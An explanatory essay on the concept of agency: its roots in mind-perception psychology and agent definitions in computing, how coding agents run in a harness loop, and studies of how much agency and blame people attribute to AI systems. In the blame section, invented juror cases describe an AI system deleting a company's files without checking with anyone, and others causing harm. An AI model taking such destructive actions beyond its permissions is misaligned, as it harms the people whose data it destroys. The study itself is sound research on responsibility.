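# Agency as the Capacity to Think, Plan and Act: Its Sources in Psychology and Philosophy, and Its Application to AI Systems

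## The definition and the terms it uses

Agency is the capacity to act. Philosophers use the word mainly for the capacity to do things for reasons. Lawyers and economists call someone an agent when that person acts for another. Computer scientists apply the word "agent" to certain programs and robots. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) traces this use to a 1973 paper. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan et al., 2023) uses "agency" for the property, "agent" for whatever fills the role, and "agentic" as the adjective.

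In a *Psychology Today* column of March 2026, *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds*, the psychologist Farid Pazhoohi defines agency as the capacity to think, plan and act. The column is about mind perception, the tendency to attribute thoughts, intentions or feelings to something else, such as a person, a dog or a machine. Psychologists often describe mind perception along two dimensions, agency and experience. Pazhoohi defines experience as the capacity to feel emotions or sensations such as pleasure, pain or fear.

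Nearly the same wording appears in marketing research. *Understanding Consumer Purchase Intention in Virtual Live Streaming* (Ji, 2026), which surveyed 197 users of the Chinese shopping site Taobao about AI-driven sales presenters, defines "perceived agency" as the perceived ability to think, plan and act. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) shortens the definition to the capacity to plan and act. Its survey measured agency by asking participants how far an entity can make plans and work towards goals, and how far it can exercise self-control. These two questions match the definitions only loosely, because they leave out thinking, which is part of Ji's definition, and add self-control, which is part of neither.

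### Where the wording came from

This usage draws on two older texts, neither of which contains the phrase. The psychological one is Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, a survey in which "Agency" labels a statistical factor, a group of ratings that rose and fell together. The factor consists of seven capacities: self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. The list includes planning and thought but not acting, unless communication counts as acting.

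The shorter wording came later. Harvard University's announcement of the survey, *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007), describes agency as an ability for self-control, morality and planning. *Causes and consequences of mind perception* (2010), by Waytz, Gray and colleagues, including two of the survey's three authors, describes it as the capacity to plan and act. Wegner and Gray later wrote a popular book, *The Mind Club*, in which they call minds high in agency "thinking doers", according to *Welcome to the Mind Club*, an article in the University of North Carolina's *Endeavors*. This is plausibly how "think" joined "plan and act", although thought was already on the original list.

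The definition of agency as the capacity to think, plan and act no longer includes memory, morality or the recognition of emotions. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (October 2026) has not dropped all three, and still lists communicating, remembering, planning, judging and controlling one's behaviour.

The computing text, Franklin and Graesser's *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996), had a different purpose, which was to distinguish software agents from ordinary programs. Franklin and Graesser defined an autonomous agent as a system that senses and acts on its environment over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, so as to affect what it later senses. They accept that a thermostat meets this definition. The 1996 definition therefore does not require thinking or planning, whereas the 2026 wording makes them part of agency. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025)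 still quotes the older definition as one of the more comprehensive available, but remarks that the AI community's conditions for agency are much looser than those people apply to humans.

The 2007 paper describes people's judgements, while the 1996 paper sets conditions that a system meets or fails. The phrase "the capacity to think, plan and act" derives from the 2007 paper, but without the word "perceived" it reads like one of the conditions in the 1996 paper.

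### Perceived agency and the agency a system has

Ji keeps the word "perceived" in the definition. Pazhoohi's sentence omits it, but the column it appears in is about how people see minds. Quoted alone, the sentence would read as a claim about chatbots themselves.

Four studies that Pazhoohi describes, conducted with Jacobs and Kingstone, show why the difference matters. Participants rated the agency and experience of chatbots built on language models such as ChatGPT, LLaMA and Claude. Even a brief demonstration tended to raise the ratings. Reading a few sample responses sometimes raised them more than a live conversation did, probably because people who talked to the chatbot themselves asked it plain factual questions, as they would a search engine. Reading sample responses doesn't change a system's abilities, so the higher ratings reflected a change in the participants' opinion.

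ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot of the 1960s, is an older and starker example of the same point. It followed simple rules for asking users about themselves, and many users confided in it as if it were a person. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that observers' habits of interpretation can create an impression of intention even when the machine has none. The same paper reports a reply from the philosophers Cappelen and Dever that the impression of agency soon collapses with ELIZA but survives long conversation with current language models. That difference between the systems is real and needs an explanation, but it does not yet establish which capacity explains it.

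People can also perceive too little agency in others. Waytz and colleagues review studies in which people attributed fewer mental traits, such as being imaginative or analytical, to members of other social groups than to members of their own. Being rated lower did not reduce anyone's agency, so a low rating does not prove that agency is absent, even among humans.

Researchers disagree about what agency AI systems have. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) denies that they have agency in any meaningful sense, because agency requires an intention of one's own, a moment of conscious decision and ultimately responsibility, whereas an AI system's aims come from its developers and users. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) defines a chatbot's agency more modestly, as a capacity for goal-directed action within programmed and learned limits. It treats this capacity as a matter of degree, low in an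 image classifier and higher in a language model that uses tools over many steps, and distinguishes it from users' perceived agency. The two papers hardly differ on the facts, since the second also denies that current systems have human-like autonomy and intentionality, but they disagree about what should count as agency.

Whether people attribute agency to a system and whether the system has it are questions that need different evidence, even on a view like the philosopher Daniel Dennett's. Gray and colleagues open with his proposal that a mind is a mind in the eye of the beholder, which could be taken to mean that there is no further fact behind the attribution. But Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and goals, succeeds or fails by its predictions, and survey ratings are not tested that way.

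### From a model call to a language agent

The systems discussed here all contain a large language model, a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next token. Tokens are words or pieces of words, represented as numbers. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for each possible next token. The software then picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the text is complete.

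A model that has had only this training continues whatever text it receives. ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* explains that such a model, given a question, may answer it or may treat it as dialogue from a crime novel and continue with the speaker's murder. Developers therefore train the model further, partly on human feedback about its responses, until it reliably follows instructions and replies like a helpful assistant.

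Suppose a town library has a small program that calculates fines for late books. Readers complain that it charges them for books they return on the due date. This happens because the program checks whether the return date is *on or after* the due date, when it should check only whether it is *after*. A librarian wants a system to find and fix the fault.

The simplest way is a single model call. The librarian pastes the code and the complaint into a prompt, and the model returns text with a corrected line. Nothing else runs until somebody makes another call. Unless the librarian copies the correction into the program on the library's computer, the program stays the same and readers go on paying.

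A chat assistant adds conversation. The librarian tries the corrected line, finds that something else has broken and reports this in a second message. The assistant seems to remember the first exchange because the software around the model includes the conversation so far in the new input. The librarian still does all the copying, running and checking.

In a language agent, a program takes over that work. Engineers often call this program a harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how it operates in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With the library's fault, the process could run like this:

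1. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools (one of them runs commands on the computer), a note of the current folder and the librarian's request.
2. It sends the prompt to the model. The output is a tool call, here a command that searches the folder for "due date".
3. The harness runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This time the output is a command to open the file that calculates fines.
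4. With the file's text now in the prompt, the next call returns an edit to the comparison, and the harness writes the edit to disk.
5. A further call returns a command to run the program's tests. One fails, because the reminder letters rely on the same faulty comparison. The error message goes into the prompt, and later calls produce a second edit and another run of the tests.
6. The tests pass. The next output contains no tool call, only a message telling the librarian what has changed, and the loop ends.

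A single request can involve hundreds of tool calls, each of which lengthens the prompt. Every model has a context window, a limit on the number of tokens it can handle in one call. When the prompt nears that limit, Codex replaces the long record with a shorter one. According to Bolin, each call to the model is stateless, so it includes everything the model needs, and the record that the harness keeps connects one step to the next.

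This makes it harder to say which thing is the agent. Bolin uses the word for the harness. The AI company Anthropic, in a definition that Bent quotes, uses it for systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools, so the model's output has to determine the course of the work. Bent's own minimum requirements exclude any system that handles each input independently and keeps no memory or context. The loop that fixed the library's program meets this requirement, even though each model call in it would not meet it alone. "Language agent" is best read as a name for the whole arrangement of model, harness and tools. The model produces whatever in it resembles thinking or planning, and the harness carries out the commands. For a bigger job, developers can run several such loops together. For example, one loop could search for faults, another could write corrections and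 a third could check them.

### Autonomy, moral agency and acting for someone else

Agency differs from autonomy, though writers often use the words interchangeably. In the library case, Codex's prompt includes instructions on when to ask the user for permission to run a command. If the librarian insists on approving each command, the system can make the same edits with much less autonomy, in the sense of working without outside control. A system can also have autonomy without much agency. *Extended Creativity* (2025) describes a system that operates on its own but whose actions have no meaningful effect in the creative setting around it. This is a demanding standard, and it makes agency depend partly on what other people find significant. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) also treats autonomy as insufficient by itself, listing it as one of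 four conditions for agency, along with interaction with an environment, adaptability and goal-directed behaviour.

Moral agency is the capacity to do right or wrong and to be held responsible for it. If the agent's edit made the library overcharge five hundred readers, the edit would have caused the harm, but it would still be unclear whether anyone could sensibly blame the agent. The agency factor in the 2007 survey included morality. The newer definition leaves it out, and Ladak and colleagues measured agency and moral agency separately. Their participants rated Cicero, Meta's AI for playing the board game Diplomacy, highest of 14 AI systems on agency but relatively low on moral agency. They rated a Tesla Full Self-Driving car highest on moral agency, so people evidently do not assign blame based on planning ability alone. *AI Narrative Breakdown* warns that describing these systems as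 independent agents diverts attention from the companies and authorities that build, buy and deploy them.

In the remaining sense, used in law and economics, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give the examples of company directors, who owe duties to shareholders, and attorneys, who owe them to clients. Franklin and Graesser had already noticed that definitions of software agents mix "one who acts" with one who acts in another's place with permission. They chose to define the former, since nobody can act for another without acting. A bacterium satisfies their definition even though it represents no one. Bent cites a proposal that gives the two ideas separate names, "agenticity" for the ability to achieve complex goals with little supervision and "agentiality" for the degree to which a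 system has real authority to represent its user. The library's coding agent could have high agenticity but no authority to alter the live fines program. The librarian, or more likely the town council, would have to grant that authority.

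## How Gray, Gray and Wegner measured perceived agency

Gray and colleagues collected their data on a public website, the Mind Survey, where visitors compared characters two at a time. Seven of the 13 characters were living humans: a seven-week-old fetus, a five-month-old baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state and the respondent. The other six were a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and the robot Kismet. Respondents saw a picture and a short description of each character. They read, for instance, that Kismet picks up social signals from sound and sight and responds with its gaze, face, posture and babbling.

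Each survey used a single question to compare every possible pair of the 13 characters, 78 pairs in all. In the survey on pain, for example, respondents judged whether the girl or the chimpanzee was more capable of feeling it. They answered on a five-point scale from "much more" for one character, through "both equally", to "much more" for the other. Eighteen surveys covered mental capacities, and six covered personal judgements, such as which character the respondent liked more.

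Visitors started about 3,400 surveys. The analysis used the 2,399 completed surveys, which came from 2,040 people and amounted to about 100 per question. According to the paper's supplement, 64% of respondents were female, 78% were white and 70% were Christian, and their average age was 30.

### What the surveys asked

The wording of the questions matters because the definition under examination consists of thinking, planning and acting. For planning, respondents judged which character was "more capable of making plans and working toward goal". For thought, they judged which was "more capable of thinking", and the question did not specify what kind of thinking. Self-control meant "exercising self-restraint over desires, emotions, or impulses".

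None of the 18 surveys was specifically about acting. Working toward a goal came closest, because it usually takes more than planning, but the question combined the two. A respondent who thought a character was good at making plans but unable to carry them out had no way to record the difference.

Gray and Wegner later included acting in their definition of agency. In *Feeling robots and human zombies* (2012), they defined agency as the capacity to act and do, but measured it by asking whether a machine could plan actions and exercise self-control. In one experiment, participants who were told about a supercomputer that could act independently, control itself and plan ahead rated its agency at 3.97 out of 5, against 1.83 for a computer described only as very powerful. The description mentioned acting, but the rating questions covered only planning and self-control, so the result doesn't show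 that people count acting as part of agency.

### How 18 capacities became two factors

For each survey, the researchers averaged the answers into one score per character. The 18 capacity surveys gave a table with 13 rows, one for each character, and 18 columns, one for each capacity. The researchers then calculated the correlation between each pair of columns. Fear and pain, for example, correlate closely if the characters that people ranked high for fear also ranked high for pain.

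Principal components analysis condenses a table like this. Each column counts as one unit of variance, so 18 columns hold 18 units. The first component is the weighted combination of columns that accounts for as many of these units as possible, and the number it accounts for is its eigenvalue. Each later component accounts for as much of the remaining variance as possible while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Gray and colleagues kept the components with an eigenvalue above 1, which account for more variance than a single column does. There were two, with eigenvalues of 15.85 and 1.46, or 88% and 8% of the total variance.

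Components are hard to interpret in this raw form. The large one here is close to an average of all 18 capacities, a scale running from less mind to more mind. Researchers therefore usually rotate their components. If the capacities are towns on a map and the two components are the axes of its grid, rotation turns the grid, which changes the towns' coordinates without moving the towns. Gray and colleagues used varimax, which turns the grid so that the towns lie, as far as possible, near one axis or the other. The new coordinates are the factor loadings. A loading is the correlation between a capacity and a factor, and its square is the share of the capacity's variance that the factor accounts for.

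After rotation, 11 capacities loaded more heavily on the factor the researchers named Experience: hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. Seven loaded more heavily on Agency. The table gives their published loadings and, in the last two columns, the squares of those loadings as percentages.

| Capacity | Loading on Agency | Loading on Experience | Variance shared with Agency | Variance shared with Experience |
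|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-control | .97 | .18 | 94% | 3% |
| Morality | .93 | .35 | 86% | 12% |
| Memory | .91 | .33 | 83% | 11% |
| Emotion recognition | .83 | .54 | 69% | 29% |
| Planning | .82 | .55 | 67% | 30% |
| Communication | .74 | .66 | 55% | 44% |
| Thought | .73 | .68 | 53% | 46% |

Self-control loads almost entirely on the Agency factor, and planning loads mostly on it. Thought and consciousness are both split nearly evenly between Agency and Experience. Consciousness was grouped under Experience because its loading there was slightly higher (.71, compared with .69 on Agency).

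Adding the product of two capacities' Agency loadings to the product of their Experience loadings gives an estimate of how closely the two correlated. For thought and self-control this is .73 × .97 + .68 × .18, or about .83. For thought and hunger it is .77, and for thought and consciousness .99. People therefore ranked the characters on thought almost exactly as they ranked them on consciousness, and their ranking on thought matched their ranking on hunger nearly as closely as it matched their ranking on self-control. The later definition lists thought first, although it is the least distinctive of the seven Agency capacities, and omits self-control, which is the most distinctive.

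After rotation, Experience and Agency account for nearly equal shares of the variance. Their squared loadings add up to 8.73 units for Experience and 8.57 for Agency, or roughly 48% each. The paper attributes 88% of the variance to Experience and 8% to Agency, which is commonly misread to mean that Agency is a minor dimension. Those figures are the shares of the two components before rotation, when the components did not yet correspond to Experience and Agency. The total hardly changes because rotation only divides the same variance differently.

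The misreading has had some effect on later work. Gray and Wegner cite the 2007 study for the claim that experience often accounts for more variance than agency. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people’s conceptions of mental life*, repeated the survey and found that the two factors accounted for 42% and 39% of the variance. They contrast this result with the original, but their figures were calculated after rotation. Most of the contrast disappears when the original study's figures are also calculated after rotation.

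Each character also has a score on both factors. God scored high on Agency and low on Experience. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* reports that the robot had moderate agency and little experience, the dog had the reverse pattern, and typical humans were high on both. These scores depended only a little on who was answering. The researchers split respondents in nine ways, for example by sex, age, religious belief and dog ownership, and tested 234 differences. Of these, 23 were statistically significant, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Most of the 23 concerned religion. Strongly religious respondents saw more Agency in God and less in the girl, the woman, the dog and the chimpanzee.

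### Agency, blame and harm

Four of the six personal judgements correlated with both Agency and Experience, with coefficients between .38 and .72. Respondents tended to prefer characters that scored higher on either factor, to be more inclined to save them from destruction or make them happy, and to think them more likely to have a soul.

The two factors correlated with different moral judgments. One survey asked which character would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death. The answers correlated .82 with Agency and .22 with Experience. Another survey asked which character it would be more painful to harm, and those answers correlated .85 with Experience and .26 with Agency. Gray and colleagues connect these results with Aristotle's distinction between moral agents, who can do right or wrong, and moral patients, to whom others can do right or wrong. On their reading,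 perceived agency brings responsibility and perceived experience brings rights.

These correlations are across the 13 characters, so they show that characters with higher Agency scores tended to get higher average ratings for deserving punishment. They do not show that someone who sees more agency in a particular robot will blame it more. With so few characters, the 95% confidence interval around .82 runs from about .49 to .94.

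The link between Agency and punishment also comes partly from how Agency was measured. The morality survey asked who was more capable of telling right from wrong and trying to do the right thing, which is close to asking who is fit to be blamed. Morality and self-control have the two highest loadings on the Agency factor, so the link with blame can't be assumed to hold for a definition that keeps thinking and planning but drops those two.

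Kurt Gray went further in the Harvard University announcement, saying that beliefs about capital punishment, abortion and torture rest on perceptions of agency and experience. The surveys did not cover any of these three topics. Weisman and colleagues doubt that moral reasoning links agency only to wrongdoers and experience only to victims. An observer of an attack might also ask whether the victim provoked it, which concerns the victim's agency, or whether the attacker feels remorse, which concerns the attacker's experience.

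### One dimension or two

Thirteen characters are few for an analysis of 18 capacities. A table with 13 rows yields at most 12 components, and their eigenvalues add up to 18, so they would average 1.5 even if every number in the table were random. The smaller component in the 2007 study has an eigenvalue of 1.46, so the rule of keeping any component with an eigenvalue above 1 was lax for a table of this size.

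The smaller component's size doesn't mean it is noise. The large component took up 15.85 units, leaving 2.15 for all the others, and the smaller one accounts for about two thirds of that. Random error would have spread those 2.15 units much more evenly across the remaining components. Each average in the table also comes from about 100 surveys, so the numbers are fairly stable.

The choice of characters is harder to defend. Including God, who has a great deal of self-control and presumably no appetite, greatly increases the separation between Agency and Experience. A survey limited to humans and animals would probably have separated them less.

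Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, increased the number of entities to 40, and to 43 in their last study. The list had roughly equal numbers of humans, animals and other things, including a rock, a chair, a cyclone, a university, Google and the iPhone's Siri. In four studies, 270 psychology students rated every entity on every capacity from 1 to 7. They rated one entity at a time on all the capacities in two of the studies, and all the entities on one capacity at a time in the other two.

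The researchers counted the dimensions using nine statistical methods, each run on 500 random resamplings of the participants. All nine methods supported a single dimension in two of the studies, and eight of the nine did in the others. One component accounted for 80% to 85% of the variance. Rocks scored lowest on it and adult humans scored highest.

The best reply is that a smaller second dimension has little chance of showing up in so short a list of capacities. To keep the task bearable, the researchers used only six to nine capacities in each study and 11 altogether. In 2007, the second dimension accounted for 8% of the variance, which with 18 capacities is an eigenvalue of 1.46. With six capacities, the same share would give an eigenvalue of about 0.5, well below the usual threshold of 1. In *Expanding the Mind Club*, a conference abstract, Tzelios, Williams and Bliss-Moreau report that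 something like agency and experience did appear when they forced the data into two factors. They rejected this solution because the weaker factor's eigenvalue was below 1. The nine methods are more refined than that rule, but they were applied to the same few capacities.

Including rocks and chairs also favours a single dimension, because they lack both hunger and self-control. Although the 2022 paper describes agency as the capacity to "think, plan, and act", its 11 capacities include neither thinking nor planning. Tzelios and colleagues acknowledge that a longer list might change the result.

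The data from the two studies are mostly consistent. In both, a single scale from less mind to more mind explains at least four fifths of the variance. The dispute is over whether the small remainder should count as a separate dimension. The correlations with moral judgments are the strongest argument that it should, because a single scale could not explain why people would punish some characters and feel pain at harming others.

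### Two dimensions or three

A different objection, from Weisman and colleagues, is that each respondent in the 2007 study compared characters on only one capacity. Someone who chose the joy survey, for example, never had to consider how joy relates to pain. The similar rankings for joy and pain show that people attribute both to the same characters, but not that they think of the two capacities as closely related.

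They therefore reversed the task and had each participant rate one or two characters on 40 capacities, from 0 (not at all capable) to 6 (highly capable). In the first study, 405 people rated either a beetle or a robot, and another 406 did the same in a repeat of the study. In another study, 200 people rated both side by side, and in the last, 431 people each rated one of 21 entities, from a stapler to an adult human. All four studies produced three factors, which the researchers named body, heart and mind. In the study of 21 entities, these accounted for 39%, 29% and 20% of the variance, respectively.

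Gray and colleagues had placed thinking, planning and self-control on one factor, agency, but in the study with 21 entities these capacities had their highest loadings on three different factors. Exercising self-restraint loaded most heavily on heart (.71), working toward a goal on mind (.57), and having thoughts on body (.60), followed closely by heart (.49).

The beetle and robot studies also have a weakness. They cover only two characters, so whatever capacities beetles have and robots lack will tend to form a group. In the first study, doing computations loaded −.73 on body, surely because people think that robots compute and beetles don't. The study with 21 entities avoids this problem and still produced three factors, but there computing loaded most heavily on heart, at .51, so the factor labels fit only loosely.

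The best defence of the 2007 result is in Weisman and colleagues' own supplement. They repeated the original survey with 248 people and again found two dimensions. They then put their 40 capacities into the original design of paired comparisons, with 549 people, and still found two. The third factor therefore came from the change of task, not from the longer list of capacities. They conclude that people have one way of sorting beings and another way of sorting capacities, and that agency and experience belong to the sorting of beings. Researchers can still reasonably use the two dimensions to study how people place a chatbot among dogs, babies and adults. But this defence doesn't address the worry about the characters, because both repeats used the same 13.

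Scores from paired comparisons have another limit. They are relative, so Kismet's moderate Agency is moderate only in the company of the other twelve.

Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There*, objects to the Agency factor because memory, morality and emotion recognition are not obviously forms of agency, and a factor that includes them along with planning may combine several different things. To test this, Malle expanded the list of capacities and had each participant judge a single agent. The first study used 28 capacities and 16 agents, including a city council and a large company, with 148 students in the analysis. A larger study used 54 capacities and four agents (an adult, a two-year-old, a cat and a home care robot), with 415 people.

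Malle used parallel analysis to decide how many components to keep. This method shuffles the data hundreds of times to remove any real connection between the columns, measures the components that still arise by chance, and keeps only real components at least that large. In the opening study, it kept three components, while the rule Gray and colleagues used would have kept four. The three accounted for 67% of the variance, and Malle named them Affect, Moral and Mental Regulation, and Reality Interaction. Affect is close to Gray and colleagues' Experience dimension. Their Agency dimension split between the other two components. Planning, morality and empathy fell under Moral and Mental Regulation, while memory and communication joined perception under Reality Interaction.

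A defender of two dimensions can point out that the two halves of Agency are still related. Varimax rotation forces factors to be uncorrelated. When Malle allowed them to correlate, the two halves correlated at .42 in the first study and between .30 and .48 in later ones. They could therefore be parts of one broader capacity, and Malle grants that they may not be entirely independent. The number of dimensions also depends on what people are asked. When Malle asked which capacities they would *want* a robot to have, five components gave the clearest result in the final study.

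The number of factors also varies with the population. Willard and McNamara (2019), in *The Minds of God(s) and Humans*, found two factors, agency and experience, among American adults and Canadian students, but three among indigenous Fijians and Fijians of Indian descent. The additional factor concerned social relationships. Malle (2021), in *What the mind is*, reviews later work on several cultures and concludes that people everywhere distinguish bodily sensation from cognition, but only some treat emotion as a separate category.

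Other studies have supported two dimensions. McMurtrie (2023), in *Investigating the Dimensions of Mind Perception*, applied several criteria to ratings from 181 people and found support for the 2007 model. Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016), in *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, avoided direct questions about capacities such as hunger, which people can hardly attribute to a machine. They still found two dimensions, emotion and intelligence, which correspond to experience and agency. Researchers studying AI mostly keep the two dimensions, partly because, as Ladak and colleagues note, they have held up with robots and predict outcomes such as people's willingness to interact with one. *Perceived AGI* (2026), which proposes four dimensions for designing believable AI characters, calls the number "genuinely unsettled" and does not claim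 that four is correct.

### Which capacities belong to Agency

For the definition of agency as thinking, planning and acting, which capacities group together matters more than the number of dimensions. Later studies that reused the 18 capacities support the definition better than the original did. When Weisman and colleagues repeated the survey, planning had the highest loading on Agency (.91, against .32 on Experience) and thought came next (.85 against .49), while self-control fell to .64. Planning and thought also had the highest loadings on Agency in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, at .91 and .86, but morality moved to Experience. In *Edible agents with perceptible minds*, a study of how people perceive food that seems to have a mind, thought loaded .92 on Agency and planning .88, and consciousness and desire also loaded on Agency. *Robots are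 both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* had less clear results. In one experiment, an analysis of 17 of the 18 capacities first gave three factors, one of them for morality and understanding emotions, and the researchers got two only by forcing the analysis to produce two.

Planning is the capacity most consistently grouped under Agency, and thought is less consistent. In Weisman and colleagues' paired comparisons with 40 capacities, working toward a goal still fell under Agency (.79 against .40 for Experience), but having thoughts fell under Experience (.65 against .54 for Agency). The wording may explain this, since "having thoughts" could describe what goes on in a dog's head, whereas "thinking" suggests effort and purpose.

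Acting is the part with the least support, mainly because so few researchers asked about it. Malle did ask about it, and in the study with 54 capacities, moving fell under Reality Interaction, along with seeing and learning, while setting goals fell under Moral and Mental Regulation. At least in that study, people's judgements of whether something could move were more closely related to their judgements of whether it could see and learn than to those of whether it could set itself a goal.

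## How much agency people see in AI systems

Kismet was the only machine in the 2007 survey, and according to Ladak and colleagues its Agency score fell between those of the chimpanzee and the five-year-old girl. Their own survey covered 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, including a rock, a river, a corporation, five animals and an adult human. The 975 participants matched the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each saw a random 13 of the 26 entities, with a picture and a two-sentence description, and answered the questions about planning and self-control on scales from 0 to 100. An entity's agency score was the average of the two answers.

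### Where people place AI systems

The adult human scored 93.72 and the rock 4.01. The AI systems ranged from 21.85, for a robotic puppy called Jennie, to 39.42, for Cicero, the Diplomacy player. ChatGPT ranked roughly in the middle of the 14 AI systems, about level with the companion chatbot Replika and the mental-health chatbot Wysa. The chicken had the lowest score of the five animals. Five AI systems, including Cicero, did not differ significantly from the chicken, but ChatGPT scored lower.

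Psychologists often express gaps like these as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Every AI system scored below the cat and the ant by at least a medium gap, and below the chimpanzee, the corporation and the adult human by a large one.

Cicero's score did not differ reliably from the toddler's, so participants apparently saw more agency in an ant than in a toddler. Half the score measured self-control, which people generally don't expect of toddlers. The descriptions probably contributed too, since they presented the ant as building nests, transporting food and defending a colony, and the toddler as walking and talking in simple sentences.

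The list also included one language agent, AgentGPT. It was described as achieving complex goals by breaking instructions into subtasks, which is nearly a description of planning, one of the abilities participants were asked about. Participants rated it only slightly above ChatGPT.

People rate ChatGPT much higher on other questions. In a conference poster, *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) reports that 529 people rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots, but below adults, on a factor called Thinking. A chatbot can therefore rank below a chicken on planning and self-control but above animals on thinking. Both results are about "agency" if the word includes both thinking and planning.

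In one survey, American adults readily accepted that language models reason, but mostly doubted that they have thoughts or intentions. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports how 470 adults without specialist knowledge rated language models on 40 capacities, from 1 to 7. Reasoning, knowing, remembering, doing computations and having intelligence fell into a group labelled cognitive. Having thoughts, intentions, beliefs, free will and self-awareness fell into a group labelled emotional. In November 2024, the first five capacities averaged 5.58 and the other five 2.14. Someone who defines agency as the capacity to think, plan and act could cite the first average as evidence that people see a lot of agency in language models, or the second as evidence that they see very little.

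### Perceived agency and blame

In the 2007 survey, characters with more perceived agency also seemed to deserve more punishment. To test for a similar link among AI systems, Ladak and colleagues asked how wrong it would be for each system to harm a person, and how much it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. With perceived experience held constant, a ten-point increase in perceived agency was associated with a 2.8-point increase on these questions. The figure for experience was nearly as high, at 2.6 points, although the usual theory is that blame depends mainly on agency. Together, agency and experience explained 11% of the variation in the answers.

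That leaves a lot to be explained by other causes. Cicero ranked first on agency, but on the moral questions it outscored only the Roomba vacuum cleaner and AlphaZero, which also plays games. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people may be responding to the harm a system could do. Cicero plays a board game, whereas a car can crash and a mental-health chatbot can hurt a vulnerable user.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans with university degrees to act as jurors, each in two of four invented cases: a faked kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. The jurors divided fault by percentage among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system itself. Afterwards they answered Ladak and colleagues' questions on planning and self-control, applied to the AI systems they used in daily life.

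About 36% of the jurors gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one case. Jurors who saw more agency in their everyday AI hardly blamed the system more. The correlation between blame and perceived agency was 0.12 (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.25), and the correlation between blame and perceived experience was 0.11. Answers to the two agency questions agreed only moderately, which weakens any correlation with them, but correcting for this would raise 0.12 to only about 0.15.

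A more serious limitation is that the jurors rated the agency of one set of AI systems and assigned blame to another. A person can think that ChatGPT has little self-control and still blame an AI system that deletes a company's files. The jurors had also just learned three legal tests for fault: whether the party took reasonable care, whether the harm would have happened anyway, and whether it was foreseeable. None of these tests is about how well a party can plan. The result is therefore only weak evidence against a link between blame and the agency people see in the system they are blaming.

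The facts of the case mattered more than jurors' general opinion of AI. Jurors assigned the AI system some fault in 39.6% of judgements about the leaked manuscript and 37.1% of those about the lost data, but in only 15.6% of those about the kidnapping and 9.5% of those about the weight-loss plan. Some of their written explanations concerned agency. One juror assigned the AI system 65% of the fault for the lost data because it had deleted the files "without checking with anyone first". Another assigned it 35%, reasoning that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it. The two disagreed about how independently the system had acted in that incident, which a question about everyday AI would not measure.

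Blaming the AI also affected how jurors treated the other parties. The researchers next told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. One juror had assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. That juror now assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user, which lowered the company's share. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, at least some of its share went to the victim or the user. Much of this was arithmetic, since the remaining shares had to add up to 100%. But in 26 of the 95 judgements where Nguyen and colleagues could allow for that, the victim or the user took on more than a proportional share. In a real trial, a victim with a larger share of the fault would usually recover less money.

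### What changes the ratings

Pazhoohi's studies showed that sample responses from a chatbot can raise the ratings. In *Brief exposure increases mind perception to ChatGPT*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2023) used only three short prompts with ChatGPT's responses, and found that the effect's size depended on how inclined each person was to anthropomorphize, or see human qualities in nonhuman things. The same psychologists studied exposure and individual differences again in *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models* (2026).

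Seeing worse output may have the opposite effect. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which 604 people answered eight factual questions with help from an invented language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Some participants rated language models before this task and others after it. Across the whole sample, the task made no reliable difference to the ratings. But among participants who had first watched a video presenting language models as tools, those who rated the models after the task gave them lower scores for cognitive capacities than those who rated them before it (4.79 against 5.33). The difference was similar among participants who had watched a video presenting the models as companions (5.41 against 5.83).

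Both experiments centered on those videos. Each video lasted under five minutes, and all had the same introduction, conclusion and explanation of how models learn from data. In the middle section, one version explained how a model generates text, one explained which tasks it is good for, and one presented it as a possible companion with agency and intentions. A fourth group watched no video.

In the first experiment, people who saw the companion video rated the models' cognitive capacities at 5.00 on average, compared with 4.47 in the other groups. Their ratings of emotional capacities were also higher, 2.15 against 1.62. The overall increase remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the video mentioned, so people were not just repeating what they had heard. The videos about machines and tools did not lower the ratings.

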